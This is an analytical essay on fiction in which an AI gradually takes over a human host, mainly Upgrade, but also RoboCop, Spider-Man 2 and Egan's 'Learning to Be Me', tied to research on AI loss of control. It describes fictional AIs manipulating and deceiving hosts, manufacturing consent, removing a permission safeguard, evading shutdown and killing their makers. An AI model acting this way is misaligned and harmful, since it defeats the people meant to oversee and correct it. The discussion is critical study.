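# Stories of AI that gradually takes control of its human host, and the fear of losing control

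## What the stories have in common

In many science fiction stories, an artificial system enters a person's life as an aid and ends up directing what that person does. A scene in Leigh Whannell's film *Upgrade* (2018) shows this change half complete. In 2046, a gang kills the wife of Grey Trace, a car mechanic, and shoots him, leaving him paralysed from the neck down. STEM, an experimental chip implanted in his neck, now moves his limbs and talks to him in a voice only he can hear. STEM has identified one of the gang, Serk, from drone footage of the murder. Grey has broken into Serk's house to look for evidence when Serk comes home and attacks him.

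In *Upgrade*, Grey is losing a fight with Serk when STEM tells him, "I need your permission to operate independently." GamesRadar's *Upgrade review* quotes the line, and the film blog *It Came From The Cineplex* (2018) describes the rest of the scene in detail. Grey croaks out a yes while Serk is strangling him. His body springs upright off the floor, blocks each punch and starts breaking dishes over Serk's head. When Serk pulls a knife, STEM takes it and kills him with it. Grey vomits after he regains control of his body.

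During the fight, STEM controls Grey only from the neck down, so Grey has to move his own head out of the way, as Bonney notes in *Upgrading Our Views*, a textbook chapter on the film. Logan Marshall-Green, who plays Grey, told Rue Morgue in *Exclusive “UPGRADE” Interview, Pt. 2* that the script already had the idea of "an emotional head on this physical stick". Whannell had meant the scene to be simply brutal, but when he saw the footage he found it funny, because Grey looks appalled while his hands fight efficiently.

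Before the fight, when Grey first walks again, the film explains that his brain gives a command and STEM makes it happen. Much later, after the fight, STEM tells him, "I no longer need your permission to act," a line quoted in Gone With The Twins' *Upgrade*. The review site Frame Rated describes Grey as a prisoner of the technology that liberated him. The trope is this reversal, in which an artificial system starts as a person's aid and comes to direct that person by stages.

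### The terms

The *host* is the person whose body, decisions or surroundings the artificial system comes to direct. The word suggests a parasite, which roughly fits Grey's case, but a host here may have no implant at all. *Gradual takeover* means a transfer of control in stages, at least the first of which the host accepts or fails to notice. Grey accepts twice, first when he agrees to the operation and again on Serk's floor. His second consent is questionable because he gives it with a man's hands round his throat and it sets no limit on what STEM may do.

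*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Nobody can reliably win the lottery without cheating, so a person who sets out to win it is not in control of the outcome, even if they do win. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Control in this sense is an active ability that includes both choosing what to do and getting it done.

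By this measure, the implant at first gives Grey a great deal of control. Before the operation, he can set goals but reach almost none of them. He cannot even end his own life, because his automated wheelchair will not dispense more than the maximum dose of his medicine. After the operation, he can pour himself a drink. This gain in control is why a host accepts the aid. It also makes the later stages hard to foresee, because the aid that will take control away has so far only added to it.

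A host loses control, then, when he can no longer set his own goals or can no longer reliably reach them. In AI policy and research, *loss of control* has a narrower meaning, usually a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. The two can occur separately in other settings, but Grey's story contains both. He fails to stop the chip, and because it sits between his brain and his limbs, he also fails at nearly everything else he might want to do.

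### Three questions

Chin and colleagues distinguish an entity, which sets a goal, from a system, which the entity uses to reach that goal. The two can overlap to any degree, and an AI can also count as an entity if its behavior is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. This distinction helps in reading the stories because it splits the vague question of who is in control into who sets the goal and who carries out the action. Another question is who can take control back, since a host may sensibly hand over a task and still be in trouble if he cannot reverse the decision.

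In Serk's house, STEM clearly controls the action, but it is less clear whose goal the action serves. Grey wants to find his wife's killers and, in the moment, to stay alive, and STEM serves both aims. But nothing in his behaviour suggests that he wanted Serk dead, and his being sick afterwards suggests that he did not. Chin and colleagues allow for this kind of case when they describe goals as layered, with smaller goals serving larger ones, and argue that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Grey has let STEM choose the means, though he may think that the larger goal is still his.

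The scene is less reassuring than it seems about whether Grey can take back control. STEM returns his body when the fight is over, and Gone With The Twins also quotes its line "You now have full control again, Grey." But STEM chooses to do this, so it doesn't show that Grey could have stopped the killing halfway through. As long as STEM keeps handing the body back, he has no good way of finding out. He learns the answer only after a hacker has removed the chip's safeguards.

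### Near misses

Several well-known films share a good part of this pattern, and they help to show what each piece of the definition is for.

The story closest to *Upgrade* is *Venom*, a superhero film released four months later. A journalist, Eddie Brock, becomes the host of an alien creature that speaks to him, lends him its strength and fights with his body. *It Came From The Cineplex* compares the two films' trailers and finds practically the same scene in both. Intruders or an enemy close in, the body starts to fight by itself while its owner looks on, and the owner is shaken when he regains control. The blog raises the possibility of copying but says it has no evidence beyond the trailers. In *Why ‘Upgrade’ is Leigh Whannell’s ‘Terminator,’ Not His ‘Venom’*, Whannell says he knew little about the character until he saw the *Venom* trailer and thought, "Oh my god, that's just Upgrade."

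Unlike Venom, STEM was made by someone. Its inventor, Eron Keen, built it for a purpose, tells Grey what it is for and at one point tries to shut it down remotely. An artificial system raises questions about who designed it, what safeguards they gave it and whether those safeguards hold, which a creature from a comet does not. Venom's relationship with its host also develops in the opposite direction from STEM's. Venom starts by rotting Eddie's organs but grows fond of him, and the two go on sharing the body as partners. Francisco, in *Leigh Whannell’s Most Underrated Sci-Fi Thriller Deserves a Closer Look*, adds that the alien often works as an escapist fantasy of power and that STEM never does.

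Jordan Peele's *Get Out* (2017) is closer to the horror of Grey's situation than *Venom* is. A surgeon transplants part of the brains of wealthy older clients into the bodies of Black victims, whose own minds survive as spectators. The victims are as helpless as Grey, but the film belongs to a different tradition. The occupants are human, with human motives, and the film is about what some people feel entitled to do to others. Its victims are caught in a trap rather than taken over by an aid they had accepted.

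*The Terminator* (1984) has no host. A machine arrives from the future to kill a woman who has never relied on it or been offered anything by it, and she can only run or fight. Whannell told Tilly that he wanted to make something low-budget like the first *Terminator*, and then had the idea "of this quadriplegic guy being controlled". He called the result his version of *The Terminator*, but he had added a person who needs the machine and is part of its plan.

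The Agents of *The Matrix* (1999) are computer programs that police a simulated world, where they have no lasting bodies. An Agent takes over the simulated body of any ordinary person connected to the system, and that body changes into the Agent's form until the Agent leaves it. This matches the end of *Upgrade* on two of the three questions, since the artificial occupant both sets the goal and carries out the action. But the Agent takes over instantly, so the human host gets no help first and has no chance to refuse. A gradual takeover gives the host many chances to refuse, which is why viewers can argue about whether Grey should have said no to the operation, to the break-in or to STEM's request on the floor.

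### Three routes to control

The stories differ in how the artificial system reaches its host. In *Upgrade*, a chip in the nervous system sits where commands pass from brain to muscle, so it can send commands of its own. The Conversation's article on *Upgrade* observes that earlier films about hybrids of human and robot often made a spectacle of the robot body, whereas here the change happens inside Grey, who looks the same from the outside.

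An AI can also gain control by giving advice. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), powerful computers work out how to run the world economy and pass their recommendations to human officials, who have every reason to follow them. The machines aren't connected to anyone's nervous system, and people still make each decision and sign each order, but the machines do the thinking that leads up to the decision.

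The last way an AI takes control is through a person's surroundings. HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), controls the spacecraft that keeps the astronauts alive, but not their bodies or opinions. An astronaut outside the ship who wants to come back in depends on HAL to open the door.

These routes take different things from the host. An implant like STEM first takes control of his actions, while his goals may remain his own for a long time, or seem to. With advice, he loses control of his goals first. He still carries out his own actions, but someone or something else increasingly chooses their purpose. Control of the surroundings can leave both intact and instead limit which goals he can achieve. By Chin and colleagues' definition, this is as real a loss of control as the other two, even though the host's mind and muscles work perfectly.

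The three routes also mix, as in *Upgrade*. STEM advises Grey before it asks to control his body. When he starts to telephone Cortez, the detective on the case, STEM warns him that she will want to know where he got his information, then suggests that he visit Serk himself. Its advice therefore helps bring about the emergency in which Grey gives his permission. Later, when Cortez is following them by car, STEM makes a self-driving vehicle crash into hers. A work belongs under the route where most of its plot happens, but the other two may also appear in it.

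### From the cinema to policy

In 2018, Francisco credited *Upgrade* with understanding "the abject horror most would have about a loss of control". Loss of control is now also a category of risk in the safety policies of AI companies. According to Chin and colleagues, xAI treats it as one of two major kinds of AI risk, along with malicious use, and Meta's policy addresses it by considering possible failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems. Governments also discuss it, and pollsters ask people how much it worries them.

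People who talk about losing control of AI may not all mean the same thing. Chin and colleagues complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length tend not to define control or say exactly what people would be losing. Someone who tells a pollster that they fear losing control of AI might be picturing a machine that hunts people, an assistant they can no longer do without, or a system that its engineers cannot switch off. Only the last clearly matches the usual meaning in policy documents.

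In the films, the machine also gains the control that the host loses. By the end, Grey's body belongs to STEM. This pattern may not hold for real AI. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control to AI through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. One of their examples is a court so swamped with AI-generated fake evidence that its judges can no longer reliably do what they set out to do.

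## Upgrade: how an implant gains control of a man's body

Leigh Whannell started *Upgrade* from a mental image of a computer moving a paralysed man's body. In Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Leigh Whannell Talks UPGRADE, Cronenberg Movies & Making Perfect Audience Moments* (2018), an interview from the week of the film's release, he says he then worked backwards, asking himself why the man was a quadriplegic and "What does the computer want?" In the finished film, the computer, STEM, wants a human body, so it arranges for a gang to attack Grey, which leaves him a quadriplegic.

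Neither Grey nor the audience learns this until near the end. Almost every step in the story therefore has two explanations, the one Grey acts on at the time and the one that comes out later.

### How control passes

Grey, who dislikes computers, takes his wife, Asha, along to deliver a refurbished car to Eron Keen, who shows them his new chip. On the way home their self-driving car malfunctions and crashes, and the gang attacks them. Months later, after Grey has tried to kill himself, Keen visits him and offers the implant.

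By the scene timings in Bonney's chapter, Grey is already walking about 28 minutes into the 100-minute film. At this point he sets small goals, such as turning a corner or sitting down, and STEM moves his body. Grey has little control to take back, because he could not move at all before the operation and would lose the ability to walk if he gave up STEM. That stays true for the rest of the film and makes every later quarrel between them unequal.

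Keen also has Grey sign an agreement to keep the implant secret, so Grey must pretend he is still paralysed. This commits him to deceiving his mother, Pamela, and the detective, Cortez, who are the people most likely to notice a change in him.

Three minutes after the walking scene, STEM speaks. In the film, it produces the voice by sending sound waves to Grey's eardrums. STEM cannot read his thoughts and hears him only when he talks aloud, so for now it has to persuade him. Grey still wants to find the men who killed Asha, but after STEM spots Serk in the drone footage, it increasingly chooses the next step. Grey could ignore the voice, and the worst that would happen is that he wouldn't find out who the killers were.

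The fight in Serk's kitchen, about 38 minutes into the film, is the first time STEM moves Grey without waiting for his commands. Keen, who has tracked the chip's movements, is furious and tells Grey to stop investigating. Grey instead goes to a bar called the Old Bones and finds Tolan, another member of the gang.

Birth.Movies.Death.'s *UPGRADE Insists On Taking Tech Seriously*, an essay on the film, uses the scene with Tolan to show how STEM handles its host. Grey enjoys the fight at first. He smacks Tolan and boasts that the killers had no idea they were up against a "ninja", and STEM replies that it is state of the art but not a ninja. When Tolan refuses to talk, STEM tells Grey to look away, then tortures Tolan until he names the gang's leader, Fisk, and dies. The goal is still Grey's, and he has agreed to let STEM act, but by looking away he gives up his only chance to see what STEM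 is doing and object.

Grey stumbles outside the bar. STEM tells him that Keen is trying to shut STEM down remotely and directs him to a hacker, Jamie, who removes STEM's "input guard", the safeguard that made it wait for permission. After that, Grey can no longer stop STEM by refusing permission, and Keen can no longer switch it off. Grey probably doesn't think of this as a decision about who controls his body, since at that moment he wants his legs to keep working.

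Soon afterwards Grey tries to give up the hunt, now that his mother has seen him walking and Cortez has come to question him. STEM first tries to persuade him, as it has before, saying that Fisk will track them down and kill them, but this time it doesn't need him to agree. About 74 minutes into the film, STEM stops Grey from moving as he lies in bed, which is the first thing it does openly against his will. It then uses his body to drive to Fisk.

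From here STEM sets the goal and does most of the acting, with some help from Grey, who can no longer refuse to fight but would still rather win than die. Fisk has implants of his own and is faster, so Grey taunts him about the death of his brother, Serk, until STEM can defeat him.

Fisk reveals that his job was only to paralyse Grey so that someone could give him the implant, and messages on Fisk's phone point to Keen. Grey and STEM kill their way into Keen's house, where Keen confesses that he has been following STEM's orders. STEM kills him, then turns on Cortez, who has followed them.

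STEM already moves Grey's limbs by this time, but it also needs to break his mind because he can still resist. During the struggle over Cortez, Grey fights for control of his body and manages to stab himself in the hand, which shows that his body is not yet safe for STEM to live in. STEM has warned him that his brain will not stand the strain of resisting. He appears to shoot himself, then wakes in a hospital bed with no paralysis. Asha is beside him and says he has been unconscious for two days since their car crashed.

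Grey is dreaming. STEM tells Cortez that it had been working towards this breakdown all along, then kills her and walks off in Grey's body. Grey's resistance has helped to finish the takeover, and he cannot want control back because in the dream he believes he has it.

### What Grey's permission is worth

Until the hacker does her work, STEM gets Grey's agreement for nearly every important step. He agrees to the operation, the fight with Serk, the interrogation of Tolan and the visit to Jamie.

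Critics disagree even about why Grey accepts the implant. The Conversation's reviewer thinks he does so mainly to avenge Asha, but according to the Birth.Movies.Death. essay, he wants his life back. The order of events supports the essay's reading. Grey has recently tried to kill himself when Keen comes to see him, and STEM offers to help with revenge only after Grey can walk.

His desperation doesn't by itself invalidate his consent. A man who agrees to emergency surgery because he will otherwise bleed to death has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks his surgeon operated without consent. But if the surgeon had stabbed him to get the case, the patient's agreement would hardly be a defense, even though he gave it in the same words and for equally good reasons.

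STEM is in that surgeon's position. It arranges the attack and then, as the Birth.Movies.Death. essay points out, feeds Keen the words that persuade Grey to accept the implant. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when Grey visits Serk's house, at STEM's suggestion, and when he visits the hacker. He needs the hacker because Keen is shutting down the chip, which Keen does after STEM has helped Grey to kill. Consent of this kind is *manufactured*, because whoever asks for permission has also caused the trouble that makes the other person need to give it.

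STEM also lies to Grey about its purpose, but the staged attack seems to undermine his consent even without that lie. If STEM had arranged the shooting and then served him honestly for the rest of his life, with no plan to keep his body, he might even choose to keep the implant after finding out. But STEM would still have had his wife killed and left him paralysed so that he would let it in, and it seems wrong to say that he did so freely. If the gang had instead attacked him by chance and STEM had merely seen an opportunity, Grey's position would be close to an ordinary surgical patient's, except that he didn't know what the implant wanted. Telling him would have fixed that, but telling him about a staged attack would only show him who he was dealing with and would not make his consent free.

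When Grey finds Tolan, though, he already knows what STEM did to Serk, and he gives permission again. He doesn't know why STEM wants him to go on, but he has a fair idea of what it may do. His permission may therefore count against him even if it is worthless as a defence for STEM. It doesn't entitle STEM to his body, but anyone who cared about Tolan could fairly ask why Grey looked away.

How much Grey is to blame depends on how far he is still thinking for himself. The Birth.Movies.Death. essay compares STEM to an abusive friend who uses the good moments to hide the manipulation, but it also faults Grey for never confronting STEM or seeking help. That criticism seems a little harsh, given the manipulation. Asking for help is also risky for him, because he has signed a secrecy agreement and has two deaths to explain.

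The input guard works the same way in all these cases. It only requires STEM to wait for a yes, whether Grey is being strangled or sitting at home. While the guard is working, Grey's agreement is a kind of password, and STEM turns out to be good at getting it. Such a safeguard protects a host from an implant that acts without asking, but not from one that can arrange for him to say yes.

### Eron Keen, who has no implant

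STEM controls Keen without being implanted in his body. Keen confesses that STEM had long dominated every part of his life in pursuit of its goal of becoming human. The film gives little detail about how this happened, but the benefit to STEM is clear enough. A chip with no body needs someone else to visit a suicidal man and arrange for it to be implanted in his neck, and Keen can do both.

Keen loses control in the opposite way to Grey. He moves and speaks for himself until he dies, but STEM appears to have been choosing his goals since before the story began.

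His behaviour in the middle of the film is hard to reconcile with this. He is surprised to hear that STEM talks to Grey, demands an end to the investigation and tries to shut down the chip. He may be rebelling after finding out that STEM is doing more than he knew, or he may be playing a part that STEM has given him. Either way, the attempted shutdown helps STEM because it sends Grey to the hacker.

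The Conversation's reviewer calls the shady technology mogul "a necessary stock character" of current science fiction, and Whannell relies on viewers knowing the type. When Keen's messages turn up on Fisk's phone, a viewer who has seen a few such films is ready to believe that a rich man had a poor one crippled to test a product. The confession presents Keen as another of STEM's instruments, but he still isn't innocent, since on any reading he helped put STEM where it is.

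Asijit Datta's article *(DIS)ABLING BODY AND CONSCIOUSNESS* (2019) quotes a line about Keen's death, "because I can build another Stem". The line makes most sense as Keen explaining why he has to die. He was also the only person outside Grey's body with any means of switching STEM off.

The Birth.Movies.Death. essay claims that STEM's plan would have failed if Grey had treated technology as a normal part of life. Keen's case counts against this, because nobody in the film understands technology better than Keen, and STEM took control of him before it took control of Grey. The claim does have some support in the film, since STEM chose Grey for having no implants, and other devices in his body might have interfered with it.

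### Putting two minds in one body

STEM is invisible from the outside. Whannell told Whittaker (2018), in *Leigh Whannell Gets an Upgrade*, that his agent had read the first draft and asked whether the hero might wear some kind of suit to make it more visual. Whannell did not use a suit, so he had to show STEM's control through acting and camerawork.

The script gave only a vague direction, along the lines of "From now on, Grey moves in a strange and stilted way," and Whannell recalls his heart rate going up in preproduction as he tried to think what that would look like. Marshall-Green sent him videos of himself walking around his backyard. Whannell replied with notes such as "Less Tin Man-y" and asked for fluid, graceful movement with no robot dancing.

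Marshall-Green told Rue Morgue that he wanted to be less like a brick and more like bamboo. Darin Inkster, a movement specialist from Cirque du Soleil, stretched him out and reset his posture before a month of fight choreography. Bonney notices the result in the first walking scenes, where Grey sits and stands perfectly straight. His improved posture is a clue that the implant is controlling his body.

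Marshall-Green worried that facial expressions would creep into the choreography and become habits, so during training he lightly tickled his face to keep it relaxed. On set, Simon Maiden, who voices STEM, sat out of sight in a booth and talked to him through an earpiece, sometimes scoring a take out of ten. Whannell could hear Maiden too, but the crew couldn't, so to them Marshall-Green seemed to be talking to himself.

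For the fights, the crew strapped a phone to Marshall-Green's torso under his clothes and locked the camera's movement to it, so Grey's body stays steady in the frame while the room swings around it. The implant controls this steady body, while Grey's face shows his fear. The cinematographer, Stefan Duscio, had used the technique in a music video and showed it to Whannell shortly before shooting began.

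Little White Lies describes Grey as "an awkward puppet" to his own moves, and Film Freak Central's *FrightFest ’18* (2018) calls him a "one-man vengeance puppet". The second review also compares the moment when Grey begs his last opponent to stay on the floor to a Buster Keaton gag. Grey pleads with the man because he cannot stop his own arms.

The fights are also fun, and viewers who cheer when the action starts have welcomed STEM for much the same reasons as Grey, and with as little information. Whannell says he wanted that reaction. The Birth.Movies.Death. interviewer, who had watched the film with two audiences, reports that he and his companions nearly high-fived when STEM first spoke. Francisco remembers a bleaker film that is no crowd-pleaser and has no ironic humour, which describes the last half hour better than the first fight.

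### What Whannell has said it is about

Whannell tells the story of the film's origin in much the same way each time. In Pollard's interview, *Leigh Whannell*, he says the image came to him while he was sitting in his backyard, along with the idea that the computer bridged the gap between the man's brain and his nerve endings. He became interested in the technology afterwards, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a book about humans merging with computers. The warning he soon found in *Upgrade* was therefore not his starting point.

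Whannell's own warning about technology is milder than the film's. He told Birth.Movies.Death. that he isn't terrified of technology but is suspicious of how much of ourselves we give to it, and his main example was the edited selves that people put on Instagram. He wanted to bring Siri and Alexa into the kind of body horror made by David Cronenberg, the Canadian director whose characters in *Videodrome* merge with 1980s video equipment. He said his five-year-old daughter thought it perfectly normal to walk into the kitchen and tell a box to play the *Frozen* soundtrack.

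Director Leigh Whannell told the Los Angeles Times (*‘Upgrade’ director Leigh Whannell brings sci-fi action thrills to our tech-obsessed times*, 2018) that he was less interested in robots than in people putting technology into themselves, and in the idea "that we invite it willingly". In D Magazine (2018), he asked, "What happens when the chip is in us and the computer is in control?" He thought the film's technology was 10 to 15 years away, although he had set the story in 2046.

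Someone who buys a smart speaker invites the technology in more or less willingly. Grey seems to do the same with STEM until the ending reveals that STEM had him shot first. The twist makes the film more frightening but a less accurate picture of phones and speakers, whose owners were not attacked to make them buy one. The interviews don't address this problem. One could argue in Whannell's defence that companies also create needs and then sell relief from them, but that comparison is much looser.

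### Where the critics disagree

The film won an audience award at the South by Southwest festival in March 2018 and grossed about $17 million. Whannell put the budget at around $5 million on the podcast Scriptnotes (2018), while other sources give $3 million. Reviews were mostly good, and reviewers disagreed more about what the film does with its hero than about whether it succeeds.

Sight & Sound's *Film review* (2019) links the hero to mad-science stories from *Frankenstein* to *RoboCop* and to the vigilantes of *Death Wish* and *The Crow*. The review describes STEM as both his "literally enabling sidekick" and his possible successor. In *Permission to Operate Independently*, Campbell argues that the film both fulfils and challenges what audiences expect of an action thriller about technology.

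The idea of the action hero as a machine fits *Upgrade* unusually well. Heroes of revenge films tend to fight skillfully without seeming to think, and viewers don't ask where the skill comes from. In *Upgrade*, it comes from STEM, the chip implanted in Grey. His grief makes the revenge seem justified, but the chip provides everything that would normally make him an action hero.

Lewton Bus' *Disability in Film* makes almost the same observation, but as a complaint. Its writer, who is disabled, enjoyed the fights and the car chase but objects that Grey becomes a hero only after a machine takes over his nervous system. The essay takes the film's message to be that "the only good disabled person is a massively enhanced disabled person", and argues that the script uses disability to support the plot, then drops it when the fighting starts. It gives better examples from the same genre. Professor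 X of the *X-Men* films leads from a wheelchair. Furiosa, in *Mad Max: Fury Road*, has a crude mechanical arm that lets her drive and grip things, but her courage doesn't depend on it.

Marshall-Green's comments to Rue Morgue are a partial answer to the essay. He praises Whannell for taking his time before the action to show the loneliness and stillness of Grey's life, and what it means to hand yourself over to someone else's care. The first act does this, partly through the scenes with Grey's mother, but those scenes show paralysis only as something to escape. Whannell's own explanation supports the essay more than Marshall-Green's comments support Whannell. He told D Magazine there was "no better metaphor" for the computer in control than a quadriplegic who can suddenly move, and the essay accuses him of roughly that, turning disabled people into a metaphor.

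This also affects how the audience judges Grey's consent. His bargain with STEM seems reasonable only if almost anything would be better than his life in the wheelchair. If the film had shown him beginning to adapt, he would have had an alternative, and his agreement would have looked either freer or more foolish. The Lewton Bus essay also presents the bargain as tempting, with a rhetorical question about who wouldn't choose Grey's new body over living with no working limbs and drinking through a straw.

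In a theoretical reading of the film, Datta writes that STEM "systematically gains total physical sovereignty" over its host, and that replacing a weak body with a motorised one turns disability into "weaponized vulnerability". He contrasts Whannell with Donna Haraway, a theorist who considers machines part of who we already are. *Upgrade* treats the machine as a separate being with its own interests, and Datta traces the catastrophe to that separation. The plot supports Whannell's side of this argument, but it is weak evidence because he wrote it.

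Critics also disagree about whether technology is to blame. Francisco reads the film as a warning about AI's power to supplant the human soul. The Birth.Movies.Death. essay says that for once "technology is not the Bad Guy" and that the villain is one particular product of it. The film's many phones, smart homes and implants mostly do their jobs, which supports this view. But STEM uses those ordinary devices a good deal, including the automated car it crashes into Cortez's, and would have had a harder time with fewer of them.

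Datta compares Grey with the hero of *Realive* (2016), a man who wakes from cryonic storage in 2084 and ends up wanting to die. He argues, surprisingly, that both men finally demand a return to the condition that technology had rescued them from, which in Grey's case is disability. Grey does want to give up the hunt, and he attacks his own hand to stop STEM. But he retreats into a dream of life before the shooting, in which he can move, Asha is alive and he has no implant. Even in his imagination, Grey doesn't live as a disabled man, and the Lewton Bus essay makes a similar criticism of the film.

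## Implants that hide the takeover from the host

Until the dream at the end of *Upgrade*, Grey can nearly always tell when STEM is moving him, because he watches his own hands do things that appal him. In other stories about implants, the host doesn't notice that a machine is acting through him, or he believes that he made the decision himself. Whether this could happen to a real person is partly a question for neurology, and brain surgeons had found part of the answer before any of these films were made.

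### Before the films

In January 1918, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk read a paper to the Vienna Psychoanalytic Society about patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was controlling them from a distance. He published it the next year as *On the Origin of the "Influencing Machine" in Schizophrenia*. The patients said the machine put thoughts into their heads, took other thoughts away and moved their bodies. They could describe its cranks, wheels and batteries, but could not explain how these produced the effects. They usually thought an enemy was operating it.

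One patient, a former philosophy student whom Tausk calls Natalija A., said her machine had roughly the shape of her body, and that she felt the blow whenever someone struck it. Tausk concluded that the machine was her body, which had come to feel foreign to her. He thought patients first notice strange changes in themselves and only later come to believe that a machine is causing them.

These patients had lost the *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's own movements and choices. They felt controlled when nothing was controlling them, the reverse of the hosts in the films. If the feeling can disappear from someone who is in charge of his body, it might also persist in someone who isn't.

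A crude version of the machine existed by the 1960s. José Delgado, a neurophysiologist at Yale University, built the stimoceiver, which recorded signals from electrodes in the brain and sent current back to them by radio. In 1963 he stood in a Spanish bullring and stopped a charging bull by pressing a button on a transmitter. Delgado presented this as control over the animal's aggression, but critics replied that the current might simply have forced the bull to stop and turn.

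Michael Crichton wrote about the technology in his novel *The Terminal Man* (1972). He had seen a hospital patient with electrodes in the brain connected to a monitoring computer. He thought the treatment horrific and was amazed that the work was happening without public discussion. In the novel, Harry Benson, a computer scientist, has seizures after a car crash, blacks out and attacks people. Surgeons place forty electrodes in his brain and connect them to a small computer, powered by a plutonium pack in his shoulder. When the computer detects an oncoming seizure, it sends a shock to stop it.

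The shock turns out to be pleasant, so Benson's brain learns to start more seizures, each of which triggers another shock. By the time the psychiatrist Janet Ross sees from the records that the seizures are coming faster and faster, Benson has slipped out of the hospital in a wig.

The computer in Benson's shoulder works as its designers specified and has no plans for him. He loses control because the device rewards the seizures it is meant to prevent, which neither he nor his surgeons foresaw. Crichton said he had intended a story about the arrogance of people who hadn't thought through what they were doing. The American Epilepsy Foundation objected that the book unfairly linked epilepsy with violence.

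### Spider-Man 2: a chip that keeps the arms out

Otto Octavius, the physicist in Sam Raimi's *Spider-Man 2* (2004), builds four mechanical arms to handle a fusion reaction too dangerous to approach by hand. The arms attach along his spine, and he controls them with his brain, though they also have some intelligence of their own. At the public demonstration, a guest asks whether arms this intelligent might end up controlling him. Octavius points to an inhibitor chip at the back of his neck, which protects his higher brain functions so that he can control the arms without them controlling him.

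The experiment then goes wrong, killing Octavius's wife and destroying the chip. In hospital, surgeons prepare to cut the arms off while he lies unconscious, and the arms kill them. At this stage the machine is clearly acting without its host, and Octavius is horrified when he wakes.

The next stage of the takeover is harder to see. Octavius hides in a ruined building on a pier, where he means to drown himself and the arms. Then something starts talking in his head, though the audience hears only his half of the conversation. He decides that his calculations were right and that he should rebuild the reactor, bigger than before. This will take money, and he protests that he is no criminal, but he soon agrees that the real crime would be to leave the work unfinished.

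In this scene, the arms persuade him without moving his body. Each step uses something he already believed or wanted, such as his pride in the design and his need for his wife's death to have had some purpose. The dead surgeons show that the arms will act to preserve themselves, but a viewer could still take the whole exchange for a grieving man talking himself into a robbery, because he dreamed of the reactor long before the chip burned out. He has no way to tell which of his reasons he would have reached alone.

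The film isn't consistent about how much the chip matters. Near the end, Peter Parker reminds Octavius that he once believed in using his intelligence for the good of mankind. Octavius then orders the arms to listen to him, and they obey, even though the chip is still broken. *Spider-Man: No Way Home* (2021) returns to the mechanical explanation. When another Peter Parker fits Octavius with a new inhibitor chip, he turns gentle almost at once, surprised by how quiet his head is.

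### RoboCop: a man who thinks he is deciding

In José Padilha's *RoboCop* (2014), a remake of the 1987 film, the company OmniCorp builds the deception into its product. OmniCorp sells military robots abroad, but the Dreyfus Act keeps them off American streets, so its chief executive, Raymond Sellars, wants to put a man inside the machine. After a car bomb maims the Detroit detective Alex Murphy, his wife, Clara, agrees to the procedure on his behalf. He wakes to find that little remains of his body except his heart, his lungs, one hand and parts of his head. He asks to die, but the scientist in charge, Dennett Norton, talks him out of it.

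In training, Murphy cannot keep up with the robots. Norton writes a subroutine that takes over his actions in combat, which makes him extremely efficient. Popular Science's *You Have Already Complied* explains that the implants, like any such device, turn activity in Murphy's brain into control signals for his body, but also send signals back into the brain. When he responds to a crime, preset algorithms determine what he does, and the returning signals make him believe that each act was his own idea. Padilha told the magazine that "the system creates the illusion of free will."

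Murphy's software controls what he wants as well as what he does, so he cannot detect its control by comparing the two, as Grey can. However honestly he examined his motives, he would find nothing wrong with them.

Murphy breaks down when the technicians' data reaches the attempt on his own life, which leads to a second modification. According to Grantland's *All Man, All Machine, All Cop*, how much he can feel in the film depends on the dopamine in his brain. His keepers drain it, and he becomes indifferent even to his family. Both modifications solve commercial problems, since he was first too slow to impress anyone and then too upset to appear in public.

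In Chin and colleagues' terms, OmniCorp sets the goals and the software achieves them. No artificial system in the film has an aim of its own in controlling Murphy's body. Murphy's illusion of control also has a legal use, because the public wants a human to decide whether a gun is fired, and Murphy can sincerely tell them that one did.

The film then moves away from this idea. When Clara tells Murphy about their son's nightmares, he overrides his programming and investigates the bombing. At the end, he shoots Sellars, although his software forbids him to harm the company's senior executives. The film attributes this to willpower and doesn't explain how it works. It also leaves open whether Murphy has really beaten the device, since a device that can persuade a man that any act was his idea could presumably persuade him that he had beaten it. Nothing on screen suggests that this has happened,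 but Murphy's own confidence wouldn't be evidence either way.

### "Learning to Be Me": a copy that waits its turn

Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me", first published in the magazine *Interzone* in July 1990, describes a takeover that a whole society has agreed to. Everyone has a small computer in the brain, called the jewel. It receives the same sights, sounds and other signals as the brain and works out what the brain would do in response. A separate device corrects the jewel when its responses differ from the brain's, and over the years they come to match.

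When the person chooses, usually in their twenties, surgeons connect the jewel's outputs to the body in place of the brain's. They soon remove and destroy the brain. The jewel can last a billion years, so most people think the exchange is worthwhile. A few fear that the exchange will kill them and leave an excellent impersonator behind.

The narrator is one of those few. He and his wife, Daphne, plan to have the operation together, but he runs away at the last minute and stays away for a year. She divorces him and writes to tell him how easy it was. He consults a psychologist, who has not had the operation and does not want it. He eventually books it again. Two months before the date, the correcting device breaks down, and he finds that he can't move any part of his body, which keeps acting without him. He concludes that he is the jewel and that the jewel has been telling the story.

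All his life until the fault, his arm had gone up whenever he decided to lift it, because the brain had made the same decision at the same moment. He had a full sense of agency but no control, and his arm was like the sunrise in Chin and colleagues' example.

Egan also makes it useless to ask the patient afterwards, because the jewel will say that it is the same person and that nothing went wrong, whether or not anyone has died. Daphne's letter is therefore worthless as evidence, however sincere it is. The breakdown is also a problem for the view that a person is just a certain pattern of memories and dispositions, so that nothing has gone wrong if the pattern survives. For two months there are two minds with different experiences, and the surgeons then destroy one of them.

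The host here is the brain, which goes to the operation without ever finding out that the jewel's thoughts no longer match its own. The jewel cannot warn the brain and does not want to, because it is looking forward to living forever.

### M3GAN 2.0: an openly shared body

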